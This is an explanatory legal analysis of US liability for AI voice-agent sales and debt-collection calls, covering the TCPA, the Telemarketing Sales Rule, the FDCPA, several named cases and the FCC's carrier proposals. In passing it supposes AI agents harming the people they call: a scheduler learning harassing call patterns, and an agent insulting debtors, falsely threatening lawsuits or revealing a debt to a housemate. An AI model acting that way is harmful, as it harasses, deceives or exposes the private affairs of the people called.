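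Without a human error rate, nobody can say whether 99% accuracy would be an improvement. If call-centre staff correctly handled 97% of refusals, 3,000 of the 100,000 people would still be called, compared with 200 if staff handled 99.8% correctly. A deployer that uses both human and AI callers could measure the difference by having reviewers listen to random recordings of each and count the refusals that never reached the suppression list. The results could also support a legal defence based on the deployer's procedures.

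## Who answers for the agent's calls

Several companies may be involved in an agent's unlawful call. Suppose SLR Holdings, the solar seller from the earlier example, buys names from a lead generator and hires a call centre to phone them. The call centre uses a platform's voice agent, which runs on another company's language model and places calls through a telephone carrier. SLR Holdings is the deployer, even if nobody there knows which software the call centre uses.

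The person who answered may be able to sue more than one of these companies. The TCPA covers the company that made the call and, in many cases, the company it was calling for. The Telemarketing Sales Rule also covers companies that knowingly help a seller break the rule.

### Who makes the call

The TCPA does not define "make" or "initiate". In a 2013 ruling requested by the satellite television company Dish Network, the FCC decided that a company initiates a call when it "takes the steps necessary to physically place a telephone call". Playing a minor part in the events that lead to a call is generally not enough. In the solar example, the call centre initiated the call because it started the campaign that dialled the number.

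A call centre cannot avoid responsibility for a call because its software chose when to dial. Under the common law, only a person or an organisation can be someone's agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a standard summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A company that runs a voice agent is therefore making the calls itself, just as it would be if it used a machine to play recordings.

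In 2015 the FCC added that a company also initiates a call if it is "so involved in the placing of a specific telephone call" that the law should treat it as the caller. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire set out this test in March 2025, in the lawsuit over the fake Biden robocalls. It quoted a Wisconsin judge's conclusion that a provider of automatic dialling services "cannot blithely sit back and blame his customers". Under the test, a court considers all the circumstances, including whether the company willfully helped its customers fake their caller ID and whether it knowingly let them use its platform for unlawful calls.

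The FCC applied the test to three apps in the same 2015 order. YouMail let people set up automatic text replies to anyone who left them a voicemail. According to the law firm K&L Gates, the FCC found that YouMail was not the caller because it had "no discernible involvement in deciding whether, when, or to whom" a reply was sent, or what it said. The law firm Perkins Coie reports that TextMe was also not the caller when its users sent invitations through the app. But Glide was the caller when it texted invitations to people in its users' contact lists, because the users had no real part in deciding to send them.

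Since *McLaughlin*, a platform can ask any trial court to reject the 2015 test. The argument is reasonable, because in ordinary English a company that knows about a call has not necessarily made it. The 2013 definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of "initiate" and is more likely to survive a similar challenge.

### Answering for another company's calls

A seller that hires a telemarketer does not initiate the telemarketer's calls, but it may still be liable for them under the law of agency. The FCC took this position in its 2013 ruling, and the Supreme Court saw no reason to question it in *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016). Because this liability comes from the common law, it is less vulnerable to challenge under *McLaughlin* than the "so involved" test is.

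SLR Holdings would have given the call centre actual authority if it had authorised the calls and kept the right to control how the call centre made them, for instance by approving the agent's prompt. Apparent authority depends on what the seller led the customer to believe. If SLR Holdings lets the agent use its brand and book visits in its calendar, the customer can reasonably assume the agent speaks for it. A seller can also ratify calls afterwards by keeping the customers they bring in when it knows the calls were unlawful.

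Lead generators make these claims harder. A lead generator might use an agent to call homeowners, then sell the names of those who are interested to whichever installer pays most. The lead generator is directly liable because it made the calls. The installer did not authorise them, so a plaintiff suing the installer would probably have to show ratification, including that the installer knew how the lead generator found the homeowners.

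The FCC treats an outside collector's call as the creditor's own, so a hospital may face a TCPA suit over calls by its collection agency's AI agent. Supplying the software does not usually make the AI platform a debt collector under the FDCPA. A platform that runs the calls itself for a share of the money recovered is more likely to count as one, because the FDCPA also covers companies that collect indirectly.

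### Knowing assistance with sales calls

The Telemarketing Sales Rule makes it illegal to give a seller or telemarketer "substantial assistance or support" if the helper "knows or consciously avoids knowing" that the seller or telemarketer is breaking the rule. The helper can be liable without having placed or controlled any calls. A platform that keeps serving a customer after repeated complaints about the customer's robocalls could be liable, and so could a lead generator that sells numbers it knows the buyer will call illegally.

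In 2023 the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, used this provision to sue Stratics Networks, a calling platform that delivered recorded messages directly to people's voicemail.

Because the rule sets a $50,000 threshold for private suits, people who receive the calls can seldom use the provision. The FTC also lacks jurisdiction over telephone companies when they act as common carriers, which carry calls for the general public. The table gives the main tests for a US sales call.

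| Company | Main legal test | Facts likely to decide the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer that runs the agent itself | It makes the call | Whether it started the campaign |
| Deployer that hires a call centre | Agency | Whether it controlled the calls, appeared to authorise them, or knowingly kept the customers |
| Lead generator or call centre | It makes the call | Whether it started the campaign |
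| Platform | "So involved" in the call; substantial assistance | Its control over lists and timing, and the complaints it received |
| Model provider | The same tests as for the platform | Whether it knew about the unlawful campaign |
| Carrier | "So involved" in the call; FCC rules on screening customers and verifying caller ID | The warnings it received and the checks it made |

### When the software chooses whom to call

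An autonomous agent may decide whom to call next, when to call and what to say. A deployer might argue that the platform has therefore become the caller. The FCC's reasoning about YouMail gives this argument some support, because the FCC listed much the same decisions, and the deployer may not have made any of them for a particular call.

However, YouMail's software also sent its replies without asking the user each time. The FCC looked at who had decided that the replies should go out, and that was the user, who had switched them on. Similarly, a deployer that uploads a list, sets a goal and starts the campaign has decided to call those people. When the software ranks the names, it is carrying out that decision. Glide's case differed because its users had not decided to send the invitations, and the messages promoted Glide's own service.

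A platform is closer to Glide if it supplies the telephone numbers or if its staff manage the campaign. Its default settings could matter too, since the FCC noted in YouMail's favour that it had not preset options that caused replies to go out. If a platform's software retries every unanswered call four times a day by default, a plaintiff can argue that the platform decided on the extra calls.

There is also a practical case for holding the platform responsible, because it can fix a fault for all its customers at once, while a small deployer may be unable to inspect the software. But liability under the TCPA depends on who made the call, and a company's ability to prevent a call does not by itself make it the caller.

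Even if a court found that a platform had initiated the calls, the deployer would not escape liability, because more than one company can be liable for the same call. The deployer could try to recover its costs from the platform under their contract, but the person called could still sue the deployer.

### *Lowry v. OpenAI and Twilio*

William Lowry, a consumer in Virginia, sued OpenAI and Twilio in late 2025, testing how far liability extends beyond the company that sends the messages. Twilio rents out telephone numbers and carries calls and texts for other businesses. According to TCPAWorld's *OpenAI Liable for Robocalls/Texts*, Fresh Start Group sent Lowry marketing texts through numbers obtained from Twilio, and he wants to hold OpenAI directly liable for them.

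Lowry seeks to represent everyone in the United States who received marketing messages generated on an OpenAI platform, if their number was on the Do Not Call Registry and OpenAI did not have their consent. TCPAWorld estimates the theoretical damages at more than a trillion dollars, based on a guess about how many calls and texts use OpenAI's models.

The FCC's 2015 test gives a plaintiff like Lowry his best argument. If OpenAI knew that a customer was using its models for unlawful messages and kept supplying the models, it knowingly allowed the misuse. A model that wrote the texts also determined what they said, a factor the FCC considered in YouMail's case. TCPAWorld's author, who is generally sceptical of the suit, thinks there "might be something" to it if Lowry can show that OpenAI knew or should have known about endless violations by its users.

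OpenAI can answer that it did not choose the recipients or send the messages. The FCC's test concerns involvement in a specific call, and knowing that some customers break the law is different from knowing about Fresh Start Group's campaign. The Do Not Call provision lets people sue over calls "by or on behalf of the same entity", which is another difficulty for a claim against OpenAI because Fresh Start Group's texts promoted its own business, not OpenAI's.

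The claim against Twilio is somewhat stronger because Twilio was closer to the messages. A company that rents out phone numbers can see how many texts each one sends and may receive complaints about them. A model provider may see only a request to write a short sales message, with no sign of who will receive it or whether that person has agreed to receive it.

The proposed class is also too broad. Consumers consent to contact from the business that wants to reach them, and almost nobody gives that consent to OpenAI, so the class could include people who had agreed to receive Fresh Start Group's messages. TCPAWorld expects the class to fail for that reason. Lowry also has to persuade the court that a text is a "telephone call", a reading the Seventh Circuit rejected for Do Not Call claims in *Steidinger*.

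No court appears to have published a ruling in the case as of December 2026. A similar suit over a voice agent would avoid the dispute about texts, and the plaintiff could rely on the ban on artificial voices. Some model providers also generate the speech, the feature that triggers the consent requirement, but the statute restricts making a call with an artificial voice, not supplying the voice.

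### The New Hampshire robocall

The fake Biden robocall of January 2024 led to legal action against several companies in the chain that delivered it. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, used AI to create the message and hired Voice Broadcasting Corporation to distribute it. Voice Broadcasting used the services and equipment of Life Corporation, which sent calls through the carrier Lingo Telecom. By the evening of January 21, two days before the primary, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls, which displayed a number associated with Kathy Sullivan, a prominent figure in state politics.

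The League of Women Voters and three voters sued Kramer and all three companies, but not the supplier of the voice-cloning software. Voice Broadcasting and Life argued that Kramer alone was responsible for the content. In March 2025, the New Hampshire court assumed, without deciding, that the two companies had not initiated the calls, but it refused to dismiss the claims because the companies might still have been involved enough to be liable. Voice Broadcasting had allegedly proposed adding a sentence telling people to call the displayed number to opt out, which suggested that it knew both the message and the number.

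Voice Broadcasting and Life later accepted a consent judgment, and Lingo settled with the plaintiffs, so no court decided whether their involvement was enough to make them liable.

Kramer never responded to the suit. In October 2025 a magistrate judge recommended holding him liable under the TCPA, although he had not dialled any numbers himself, because Voice Broadcasting and Life had acted as his agents. The judge also recommended awarding each of the three voters $7,500, most of it under state election law (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Report and Recommendation*, 2025). The League of Women Voters reports that the court then entered judgment against him on all four claims and barred him from organising similar deceptive calls nationwide. Because Kramer had defaulted, the court took the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so the case is weak authority on how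 to prove agency when a defendant contests it.

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) also fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which prohibits faking caller ID to defraud or cause harm. A state jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The acquittal did not block the voters' civil claims, which required less proof.

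The FCC pursued Lingo for vouching for the calls' caller ID. Under the STIR/SHAKEN system, carriers attach a digital signature to a call to show how confident they are in its caller ID. The highest rating, "A", means the carrier knows its customer and the customer has the right to use the number. According to CyberScoop, Lingo told the FCC that it had carried 3,978 of the calls, and it had signed all of them with an A. The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty. In August 2024 Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and follow a compliance plan, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

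The FCC penalized Kramer for faking his caller ID and Lingo for rating the calls incorrectly, not for the use of an AI voice. Most deployers want customers to call back and have little reason to fake their numbers, so these cases are little guide to how the FCC would treat an ordinary sales agent that calls without consent.

A carrier can also be liable under the TCPA if it keeps carrying calls after enough warnings. In a 2023 case brought by Florida's attorney general, a federal court refused to dismiss claims against Smartbiz Telecom, which had received about 250 notices of fraudulent calls on its network and continued to connect them.

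### Connecting the voice to a company

None of these tests helps a person who cannot find out who called. In 2025 a court dismissed a lawsuit over calls from "Ashley" because the plaintiff had not connected the voice to the defendant. The name alone proves little, because different companies can give their agents the same name and voice.

The plaintiff in *Ortega v. Powur* lost at the pleading stage even though he had learned a good deal about who was calling him. According to Faegre Drinker's *W.D. Texas Dismisses TCPA Claims at Pleading Stage* (2026), he received several calls about solar products in April 2025, although his number was on the Do Not Call Registry and he had repeatedly asked the callers to stop. He pretended to be interested and booked an appointment to find out who they were. The telemarketer gave a false business name and the address of a nonexistent website. The next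 day a man called and said that he was from Powur, a solar company, and that its "marketing team" had made the earlier calls.

On March 13, 2026, a federal court in Texas dismissed the claims because the plaintiff, who had no lawyer, had not alleged enough facts to make it plausible that the unidentified telemarketers were Powur's agents.

The decision is hard on a plaintiff who had traced the calls to a man claiming to represent the company. Contracts and payment records would show who hired the telemarketers, but plaintiffs usually see them only after a case gets past this stage. Faegre Drinker notes that courts more often consider the question at summary judgment. Still, anyone can claim to work for a company, and a "marketing team" could be an independent lead generator that Powur did not control.

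AI callers can make this problem worse because an agent cannot reveal a name that its instructions and tools do not contain, whereas an employee who stays on the line may mention a manager or the real name of the business. A lead generator might leave the name out because it has not yet decided which installer will buy the lead.

Plaintiffs are in a much better position when the caller identifies the business. In *Koeller v. TD Synnex*, a federal court in California let most of a plaintiff's TCPA claims proceed in July 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ Alleged Self-Identification and the Rule 12(b)(6) Pleading Standard* (2026) describes it as a case where the defendants had allegedly identified themselves. Rachel Grant has similar evidence against Credit One Bank, because the voicemails allegedly named it. A deployer that follows the disclosure rules therefore gives plaintiffs the evidence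 they need. Hiding its name makes it harder to sue but breaks another rule.

Someone who receives anonymous AI calls should keep any voicemails, note the date and phone number of each call, and ask the agent for the legal name of the business. If that fails, a plaintiff can sometimes sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for permission to demand that the carrier identify the customer behind the calls. This works only if the carrier knows who that customer is.

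### The FCC's proposals for carriers

FCC rules require the carrier that first puts a call on the public network to know its customers and take effective measures to stop them from placing illegal calls. Carriers must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the providers sending them calls are not passing on large volumes of illegal traffic. In 2026 the FCC proposed making these duties more specific.

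In April the FCC asked for comment on requiring carriers to collect, verify, keep and later recheck customers' identifying information. In May it adopted a second proposal, on "upstream" providers, the companies from which a carrier receives calls. Carriers would have to investigate these providers, monitor their traffic, and refuse service to likely sources of illegal calls. The FCC (2026) also wants stricter standards for the ratings that carriers give to caller ID, which were the problem in Lingo's case.

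The FCC's July proposal, *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), suggests ways to keep bad providers out of the database, a public register in which voice providers describe their businesses and their measures against illegal calls. A carrier may not accept calls directly from a provider that is missing from it. By the FCC's count, the database has more than 11,000 filings.

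The FCC is also concerned that some companies are voice service providers without realising it. It reads the term broadly, so a company can qualify whatever technology it uses or whatever it calls its service, even if it does not serve the end user directly. The agency says this clarifies who is already covered and does not add new companies.

An AI platform could be one of the companies that have overlooked the duty to register. If it sells telephone numbers and calling minutes with its agent, it looks much like the resellers of internet calling that already have to register. A platform that makes each deployer connect its own carrier account has a better argument that it supplies only software. If platforms had to register, a regulator could cancel the registration of one that tolerated unlawful calls, and carriers would then have to refuse calls directly from it.

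Better customer records would help to identify the company behind a number, which the plaintiff in *Ortega* could not do for the first calls he received. But the records might not identify the deployer. In the solar example, the carrier's customer could be the platform or the call centre, and the carrier might not know of SLR Holdings.

The proposals would reveal much less about whether a caller is an AI. The definition of voice service does not depend on who or what is speaking, and a caller ID rating does not indicate whether the voice is synthetic. Customer records would not show whether the deployer had consent or whether its agent recorded refusals correctly. The FCC could learn more by asking providers to state in their filings whether they supply synthetic voices. It appears not to have adopted any of the three proposals yet.

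## Proof, intent and penalties when no human made the call

A person who has identified the company behind a call must still prove that the call was unlawful. This can be difficult with an AI caller even when the company broke the rules, because parts of the law assume a human caller. Plaintiffs have usually recognised machines because they did not sound human. Some rules depend on what the caller intended, and some defences depend on how the company trained its staff.

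### Proving that the voice was artificial

In a claim under section 227(b) of the TCPA, the plaintiff has to show that a machine was speaking. The plaintiff must describe in the complaint something about the call that suggests a machine, rather than just repeat the phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice." Otherwise, the court will dismiss the case before the company has to hand over any records.

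Courts have accepted fairly modest descriptions. In *Blair v. Assurance IQ LLC* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington considered car-insurance calls that Douglas Blair received in December 2022. He answered one and said the speaker's tone, cadence and timing sounded "unnaturally perfect". He then received three voicemails that he described as identical, each left at 10:02 a.m. on a different day. The judge found both descriptions sufficient at that stage.

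A Kansas federal court reached a similar result in June 2026 in *Mayhew v. Home Care Pulse*. According to TCPAWorld's *SAME MESSAGE. SAME NUMBER. SAME RESULTS*, Matthew Mayhew received 14 voicemails from one number, all inviting him to take a survey. None used his name, and some began mid-sentence. The company objected that he had called the messages "the same" rather than "identical". TCPAWorld's *PRETTY SIMPLE* (2026) reproduces the judge's answer that the transcripts matched and that a live caller would hardly start mid-sentence.

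A large number of calls does not prove that the voice was artificial or prerecorded. Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2025) reports that Antonio Fluker alleged Ally Financial had called him about forty times a month for twenty months over a car loan. The Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal of his claim in *Antonio Fluker, Jr. v. Ally Fin., Inc* (2025) because he had not described the calls themselves. It would have been enough to allege that he could not interrupt the speaker or that there were long silences in the middle of a message.

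A good AI agent gives the listener none of these clues. It stops when someone interrupts, uses the customer's name, and can word every voicemail differently. The deployer can have the software add hesitations if the voice sounds too perfect. Many people who receive such a call will never suspect a machine, and those who do may have only their suspicion to put in a complaint.

Plaintiffs can look for evidence outside the call. In *Newman v. Abstrakt Marketing Group*, described in TCPAWorld's *DENIED!* (2026), the complaint cited the defendant's web page, which promoted "voicemail drops", and the court refused to dismiss the case. Companies that use AI callers often advertise this to investors or customers, and platforms publish lists of their clients. If the agent announced itself as an AI assistant, as Credit One's allegedly did, the plaintiff needs little other evidence.

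### When the company's records decide the case

General evidence about a company's technology may get a plaintiff past the first stage of a lawsuit but fail later. Gail Wofford, who had no lawyer, sued the debt collector Portfolio Recovery Associates after receiving hundreds of calls. In *Wofford v. Portfolio Recovery Associates* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the collector without a trial. An executive of LiveVox, which built the calling system, had sworn that the collector's version could not use an artificial or prerecorded voice.

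Wofford said she recalled prerecorded messages but gave no details, and a child had erased her answering machine. She also pointed out that other LiveVox products could play recordings. The judge called this speculation, because liability under the statute depends on the voice the calls actually used, not on what the vendor's other equipment could do.

A deployer whose agent made the calls could not obtain a sworn statement like LiveVox's, because the platform sells artificial speech. The platform's logs normally show which calls the software handled and which voice it used, so the plaintiff's main difficulty is avoiding dismissal before the deployer must produce them. A call centre that mixes employees and agents could still defeat a plaintiff like Wofford if its logs do not show whether a person or software was speaking and her only evidence is her memory.

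The Telemarketing Sales Rule requires sellers and telemarketers to keep a record of each call for five years. According to the eCFR, the record must include the time to the nearest second, the outcome, the script, and whether the call used "a prerecorded message", among other details. The list does not mention artificial voices. A seller that believes its conversational agent plays no recording could enter "no" for that item, and nothing in the record would show that a machine was talking.

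The rule also requires keeping a copy of each substantially different script. An AI agent has a prompt instead, so a careful seller would keep every version of it. The rule requires a record of the name and any alias of each employee who sells by phone, but a campaign without salespeople would have no names to record.

The CFPB's *Record retention* requires debt collectors to keep evidence of compliance or noncompliance from the start of collection until three years after their last collection activity on the debt. Call recordings have a separate retention period of three years from the call. An AI agent's transcripts and summaries and the scheduler's log are probably evidence of compliance, and the rule for recordings does not mention them.

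The different retention periods for transcripts and recordings can leave the software's transcript as the only record of a call. If an agency's AI agent calls a man in March 2027 and the agency works on his debt until March 2031, it must keep the transcript until March 2034 but may delete the audio in March 2030. Once the audio is gone, nobody could discover that the speech recognition had dropped a "not". People can also bring TCPA claims for four years, a year longer than the agency must keep the recording, although a company that expects a lawsuit has a general duty to preserve evidence. Keeping the audio as long as the transcript would avoid both problems.

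### Intent to annoy, abuse or harass

The bans on repeated calls in the FDCPA and the Telemarketing Sales Rule apply only to a caller who acts "with intent to annoy, abuse, or harass". Callers seldom admit this intent, so courts infer it from calling patterns, such as a collector redialing seconds after the debtor hangs up or continuing to call after a request to stop.

Regulation F's presumption makes a violation easier to prove when a debt collector exceeds the call limit, whether a person or a program placed the extra call. Intent matters more when a collector stays within the limit but calls in a harassing pattern. It also matters more for telemarketers, because the presumption does not apply to them.

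Because the law treats software as its user's instrument, a court would have to look for intent in the people who set up the agent. This is straightforward if a manager sets the scheduler to redial every five minutes, because the setting is equivalent to an order to staff and leaves a better record.

Intent is harder to judge when a scheduler works out its own timing. If a deployer tells it only to maximise repayment, it might learn that people pay after several calls in quick succession. This is plausible, since borrowers in the Chinese lending study repaid slightly more when calls came closer together. The deployer would say that it wanted the money and had no wish to annoy anyone, but a human collector who calls ten times in a morning also wants the money and means to get it through harassment.

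That comparison works only if someone at the company knew about the pattern. Once a manager has seen the call reports or a run of complaints and left the scheduler alone, a court could reasonably infer intent. Before then, the company has been careless, perhaps very careless, but that does not amount to intent. No court appears to have ruled on such a case. A lack of intent protects debt collectors less than sellers, because the FDCPA also bans conduct whose "natural consequence" is to harass, which requires no proof of intent. A collector's AI agent that insulted a debtor would break that rule even if nobody had told it to.

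### Wilful and knowing violations

Intent also affects the size of an award. The TCPA, printed in the U.S. Code as *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, lets a court award up to three times the basic damages if the defendant "willfully or knowingly" broke the law. Courts disagree about whether the caller must have known that the call was illegal, or only that it was calling without consent.

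Typically, the plaintiff told an employee to stop and the calls continued. Blair lost his claim for triple damages, with permission to try again, because his complaint did not allege that the company acted wilfully or knowingly. In a case against the car lender Credit Acceptance, described in TCPAWorld's *RINGING UP TROUBLE* (2026), the plaintiff alleged further calls after giving notice but gave no dates and did not say what the calls were about. The court found this insufficient for triple damages.

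The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work. When someone tells an AI agent to stop calling, no employee hears the request, so a deployer could argue that the next call was not a knowing violation. This argument is weak if the agent recorded the request. A company that receives a letter has notice of its contents even if nobody opens it, and a deployer that chooses software to take its customers' messages should likewise have notice of those messages.

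A company's argument that it did not know a call was unlawful is stronger if its software misheard the refusal, because its records then don't show one. A plaintiff could reply that the company had tested the agent and knew that it missed one refusal in a hundred. But a court might not triple the damages on that basis, because knowing that some calls will be unlawful is different from knowing that a particular call is. A company with a poor speech recogniser could therefore owe less than one whose software records refusals correctly but whose scheduler fails to act on them.

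Federal agencies work under standards that are easier to apply to software. The FTC can seek civil penalties from a company that actually knew its conduct was prohibited, or whose knowledge is "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". The FTC can meet the second test by showing that a reasonable company would have known, without finding any individual who did. The FCC can add up to $10,000 to its ordinary penalty when a company intended the violation, and it then has four years to act instead of one.

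### Defences that assume trained staff

A company has no general defence of honest mistake when its agent calls a mobile phone because of a faulty consent record. TCPAWorld's post on *Mayhew* notes that this makes artificial-voice claims riskier for callers than Do Not Call claims. The protection for companies that rely on the Reassigned Numbers Database covers only one kind of error.

The TCPA gives a company a defence to Do Not Call claims if it has set up and carried out, with due care, "reasonable practices and procedures" to prevent unlawful sales calls. This wording does not mention employees, so tests and software controls can satisfy it as well as a training course can.

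The Telemarketing Sales Rule's safe harbour is more specific. As the eCFR sets it out, a seller must show that, as a routine practice, it:

- has written procedures for honouring do-not-call requests;
- has trained its personnel, and any entity that helps it comply, in those procedures;
- keeps its own do-not-call list and checks numbers against a copy of the national registry that is no more than 31 days old;
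- monitors and enforces the procedures.

The safe harbour also requires that the unlawful call resulted from an error. It covers only do-not-call violations, so it does not excuse a call at 3 a.m. or a prerecorded sales message sent without written consent.

In a human call centre, training means a class for new staff, and monitoring means supervisors listening to calls. As with the FCC's training rule, a seller with no callers can train only the people who run the agent, such as those who write the prompt or load the lists. The platform is probably an "entity" that helps the seller comply, so the seller should also train the platform's staff, or at least give them the procedures in writing.

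The safe harbour covers a call that results from an error, but not from a "failure to obtain any information necessary to comply" with the person's request. If the agent mishears "take me off your list", the FTC could argue that the seller never obtained the information. The seller could answer that the phrase concerns callers who don't bother to ask which number to remove, and that mishearing is an ordinary mistake a human could also make. The seller's reading seems better, because otherwise the safe harbour would exclude one of the most common errors it is meant to cover. The seller would still need to show that it really monitored calls, checking the audio as well as the transcripts.

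The U.S. Code gives debt collectors a bona fide error defence, which excuses a collector that proves its violation was unintentional and resulted from a genuine error "notwithstanding the maintenance of procedures reasonably adapted to avoid any such error". The Supreme Court held in 2010 that the defence does not cover a collector's misreading of the FDCPA, so an agency that programs its AI agent with the wrong call limit because it misunderstood the law cannot use it.

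An agency also cannot rely on others to catch errors. In *Owen v. I.C. System* (2011), the Eleventh Circuit reversed a ruling for a collector because the company had relied on the creditor to send accurate balances and had no adequate checks of its own. A collector that relies on a platform's promise that its agent is "FDCPA-compliant" is open to the same objection.

The defence depends on procedures aimed at the particular mistake. Suppose Northgate's agent tells Maria Lopez's housemate about her hospital bill. A prompt instruction such as "never discuss the debt with anyone else" is like a memo to staff, and the court would ask what happened when the model ignored it. Separate software that withholds the balance until the person on the call passes an identity check is a much stronger procedure. In *Wofford*, the collector won partly because its vendor had built the system without the ability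 to autodial, and the judge treated that technical limit as better evidence than what the vendor's other products could do.

If Northgate learns from testing that its agent reveals a debt to the wrong person in one call in 500 and uses the agent anyway, a plaintiff will argue that the next disclosure was not an accident. But human call centres also know that their staff make mistakes, and the defence does not require perfection. Treating a measured error rate as proof of bad faith would discourage collectors from measuring. A court would do better to consider what the collector did after it learned the rate.

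### What 30,000 calls could cost

Suppose a deployer's agent calls 10,000 people three times each on their mobile phones without consent:

10,000 people × 3 calls = 30,000 calls

30,000 calls × $500 = $15 million

30,000 calls × $1,500 = $45 million

The higher figure applies if the court triples the damages for every call. If employees had placed the same calls without an autodialer, nobody would have a claim under section 227(b).

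Sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry can bring further damages. The federal court in *Noviello v. Adam Wines Consulting LLC* (2023) acknowledged that courts have allowed a person to recover under both section 227(b) and section 227(c) for the same call, but it found no authority for two awards under section 227(c) alone. The registry claims could therefore at most double the totals.

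Debt collectors face much lower limits under the FDCPA. A person who sues alone can recover any actual loss, legal fees and up to $1,000 more. In a class action, the additional sum for all class members other than the named plaintiffs is limited to $500,000 or 1% of the collector's net worth, whichever is less. If the 30,000 calls also broke the FDCPA and the collector had a net worth of $20 million, the limit would be $200,000, or $20 for each person called.

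The $1,000 limit on statutory damages applies per lawsuit, not per violation. A collector that has already exceeded the call limit with one debtor adds little to its maximum statutory damages by calling that debtor fifty more times, although the court may consider persistence and intent when it sets the amount. An AI agent weakens the deterrent further because the extra calls cost almost nothing to place. The TCPA would normally deter these calls, but not if the debtor has consented to artificial-voice calls.

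The table compares the maximum amounts for the 30,000 calls, assuming for each row that they broke the rule listed there. The agencies adjust their figures for inflation, and the table uses those set in January 2025.

| Claim | Maximum | Total for 30,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| TCPA, artificial voice | $500 a call, or $1,500 if wilful or knowing | $15 million, or $45 million |
| TCPA, Do Not Call rules | Up to $500 a call, or $1,500 if wilful or knowing | Up to $15 million, or $45 million |
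| FDCPA class action | $500,000 or 1% of net worth, plus actual losses | $500,000 at most, plus actual losses |
| Telemarketing Sales Rule, civil penalty | $53,088 a violation | About $1.6 billion |
| CFPB civil penalty | $7,217 a day, $36,083 if reckless, $1,443,275 if knowing | Depends on the number of days |

A court is unlikely to impose $1.6 billion on an ordinary seller, because judges must consider its culpability and its ability to pay. The Constitution may also limit private awards. A jury verdict against the marketing company ViSalus over about 1.85 million prerecorded calls led to damages of $925 million, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit told the trial court to consider whether so large a sum was constitutional. Most companies settle for far less than the theoretical total, but a larger total increases the pressure to settle.

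### Whether a uniform agent makes class actions easier

Few people would hire a lawyer over $1,500, so a company's exposure depends on whether the court certifies a class. To do so, the judge must find, among other things, that questions common to the class outweigh individual ones.

Prerecorded campaigns often meet this test. In March 2026, a Nevada federal court certified a class against a Las Vegas real estate agent, Britney Gaitan, who had uploaded a list of homeowners and used software to send them a prerecorded voicemail. Duane Morris' *Nevada Federal Court Certifies A $3 Million Dollar TCPA Class Action* treats the case as a warning to individual agents as well as companies.

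An AI agent says something different to each person, but its words don't matter to a claim about consent. The claim depends on the voice being artificial, which is true of every call the agent placed. The agent's logs also list every number it dialled, which should help plaintiffs where courts require a reliable way to identify class members. That requirement defeated certification in a Pennsylvania case summarised in Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026).

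Consent remains the main obstacle to a class claim, especially if some people agreed aloud, as in the *DentalPlans* case. If everyone on the list agreed through the same web form, the court can judge the form once. But a company must do more than raise the issue. When Credit Acceptance argued that consent would vary from person to person, the court relied on a Sixth Circuit decision that "the mere mention of a defense" does not defeat a class claim.

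Class claims about what the agent said are harder to bring. A language model might threaten a lawsuit in 400 of 30,000 calls and phrase the threat differently each time. The plaintiffs' lawyers can search the transcripts for such threats, but they would still have to show that each one was false for that debtor. If the prompt included an instruction to threaten lawsuits, it would be common evidence for the class.

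A defendant that defeats class certification can end the case cheaply by paying the named plaintiff. Brian Clark sued Via Renewables over ten prerecorded calls and twice failed to have a class certified. While he appealed, the company had a courier deliver $45,001 in cash to his lawyer's office. Burr & Forman's *California Court Holds Cash Payment Moots Class Representative's Claims* reports that in June 2026 the court held the payment left him with no live claim. He received three times the $15,000 that ten calls would bring at the tripled rate of $1,500 each, but far less than a class might have claimed.

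### Complaints and enforcement in 2026

Federal consumer protection suits reached a ten-year high in 2025. Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* cites a report by the legal-data company Lex Machina, which attributes the growth to credit-reporting and telemarketing disputes and expects AI tools to add more. The complaints below contain only allegations. Plaintiffs often plead that a voice was "artificial or prerecorded" without specifying which, because either is enough, so what the press calls an AI case may turn out to involve an ordinary recording.

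On February 24, 2026, a proposed class action accused Mortgage One Funding, a Michigan lender, of using a synthetic or prerecorded voice to offer refinancing to people who had not agreed to it. Inman's *Class Action Accuses Lender Of Unsolicited AI-Generated Cold Calls* reports that the complaint puts total damages above $5 million, which would take more than 10,000 calls at the basic rate. The suit covers calls by the lender or by telemarketers working for it. By contrast, the July complaint against the mass-tort law firms, reported by Law360, alleges outright that AI generated the calls.

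In November, a Massachusetts man sued Cambridge Honda, seeking class-action status, over repeated calls asking whether he wanted to sell his car. Despite its headline, *Honda Dealer Sued For 'Obnoxious' AI Robocalls* (Kalmowitz, 2026) describes the calls as prerecorded in the text.

Two suits filed that month concern Allstate insurance. Levine (2026), in *Allstate Sued Over AI-Voice Insurance Sales Calls*, describes the first, *Baus v. Allstate*, which names the insurer, a local Allstate agency and a lead generator. A Washington State man says that "Lisa with Consumer Insurance Association" called his home phone in November 2022, and that he recognised a machine by its unnatural pauses, out-of-place phrases and identically repeated questions. According to the complaint, he told the agency that it was an AI call and asked it to stop, but he received three more calls. A lawyer for the lead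 generator admitted that the company had called him but denied that the voice was artificial or prerecorded.

The *Baus* suit was filed exactly four years after the first call, at the end of the limitations period for TCPA claims. If the caller had been a debt collector, it could lawfully have deleted its recordings a year earlier. The case may therefore depend on whether the lead generator kept logs that show whether a human or a machine was speaking.

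The second suit, *Fennessy v. Allstate*, concerns calls from July 2026. The calls allegedly included a voicemail from "Eliza with Allstate" that mentioned a quote requested online. The plaintiff denies consenting, so the dispute may depend on whether an online request exists, who made it, and what the form said.

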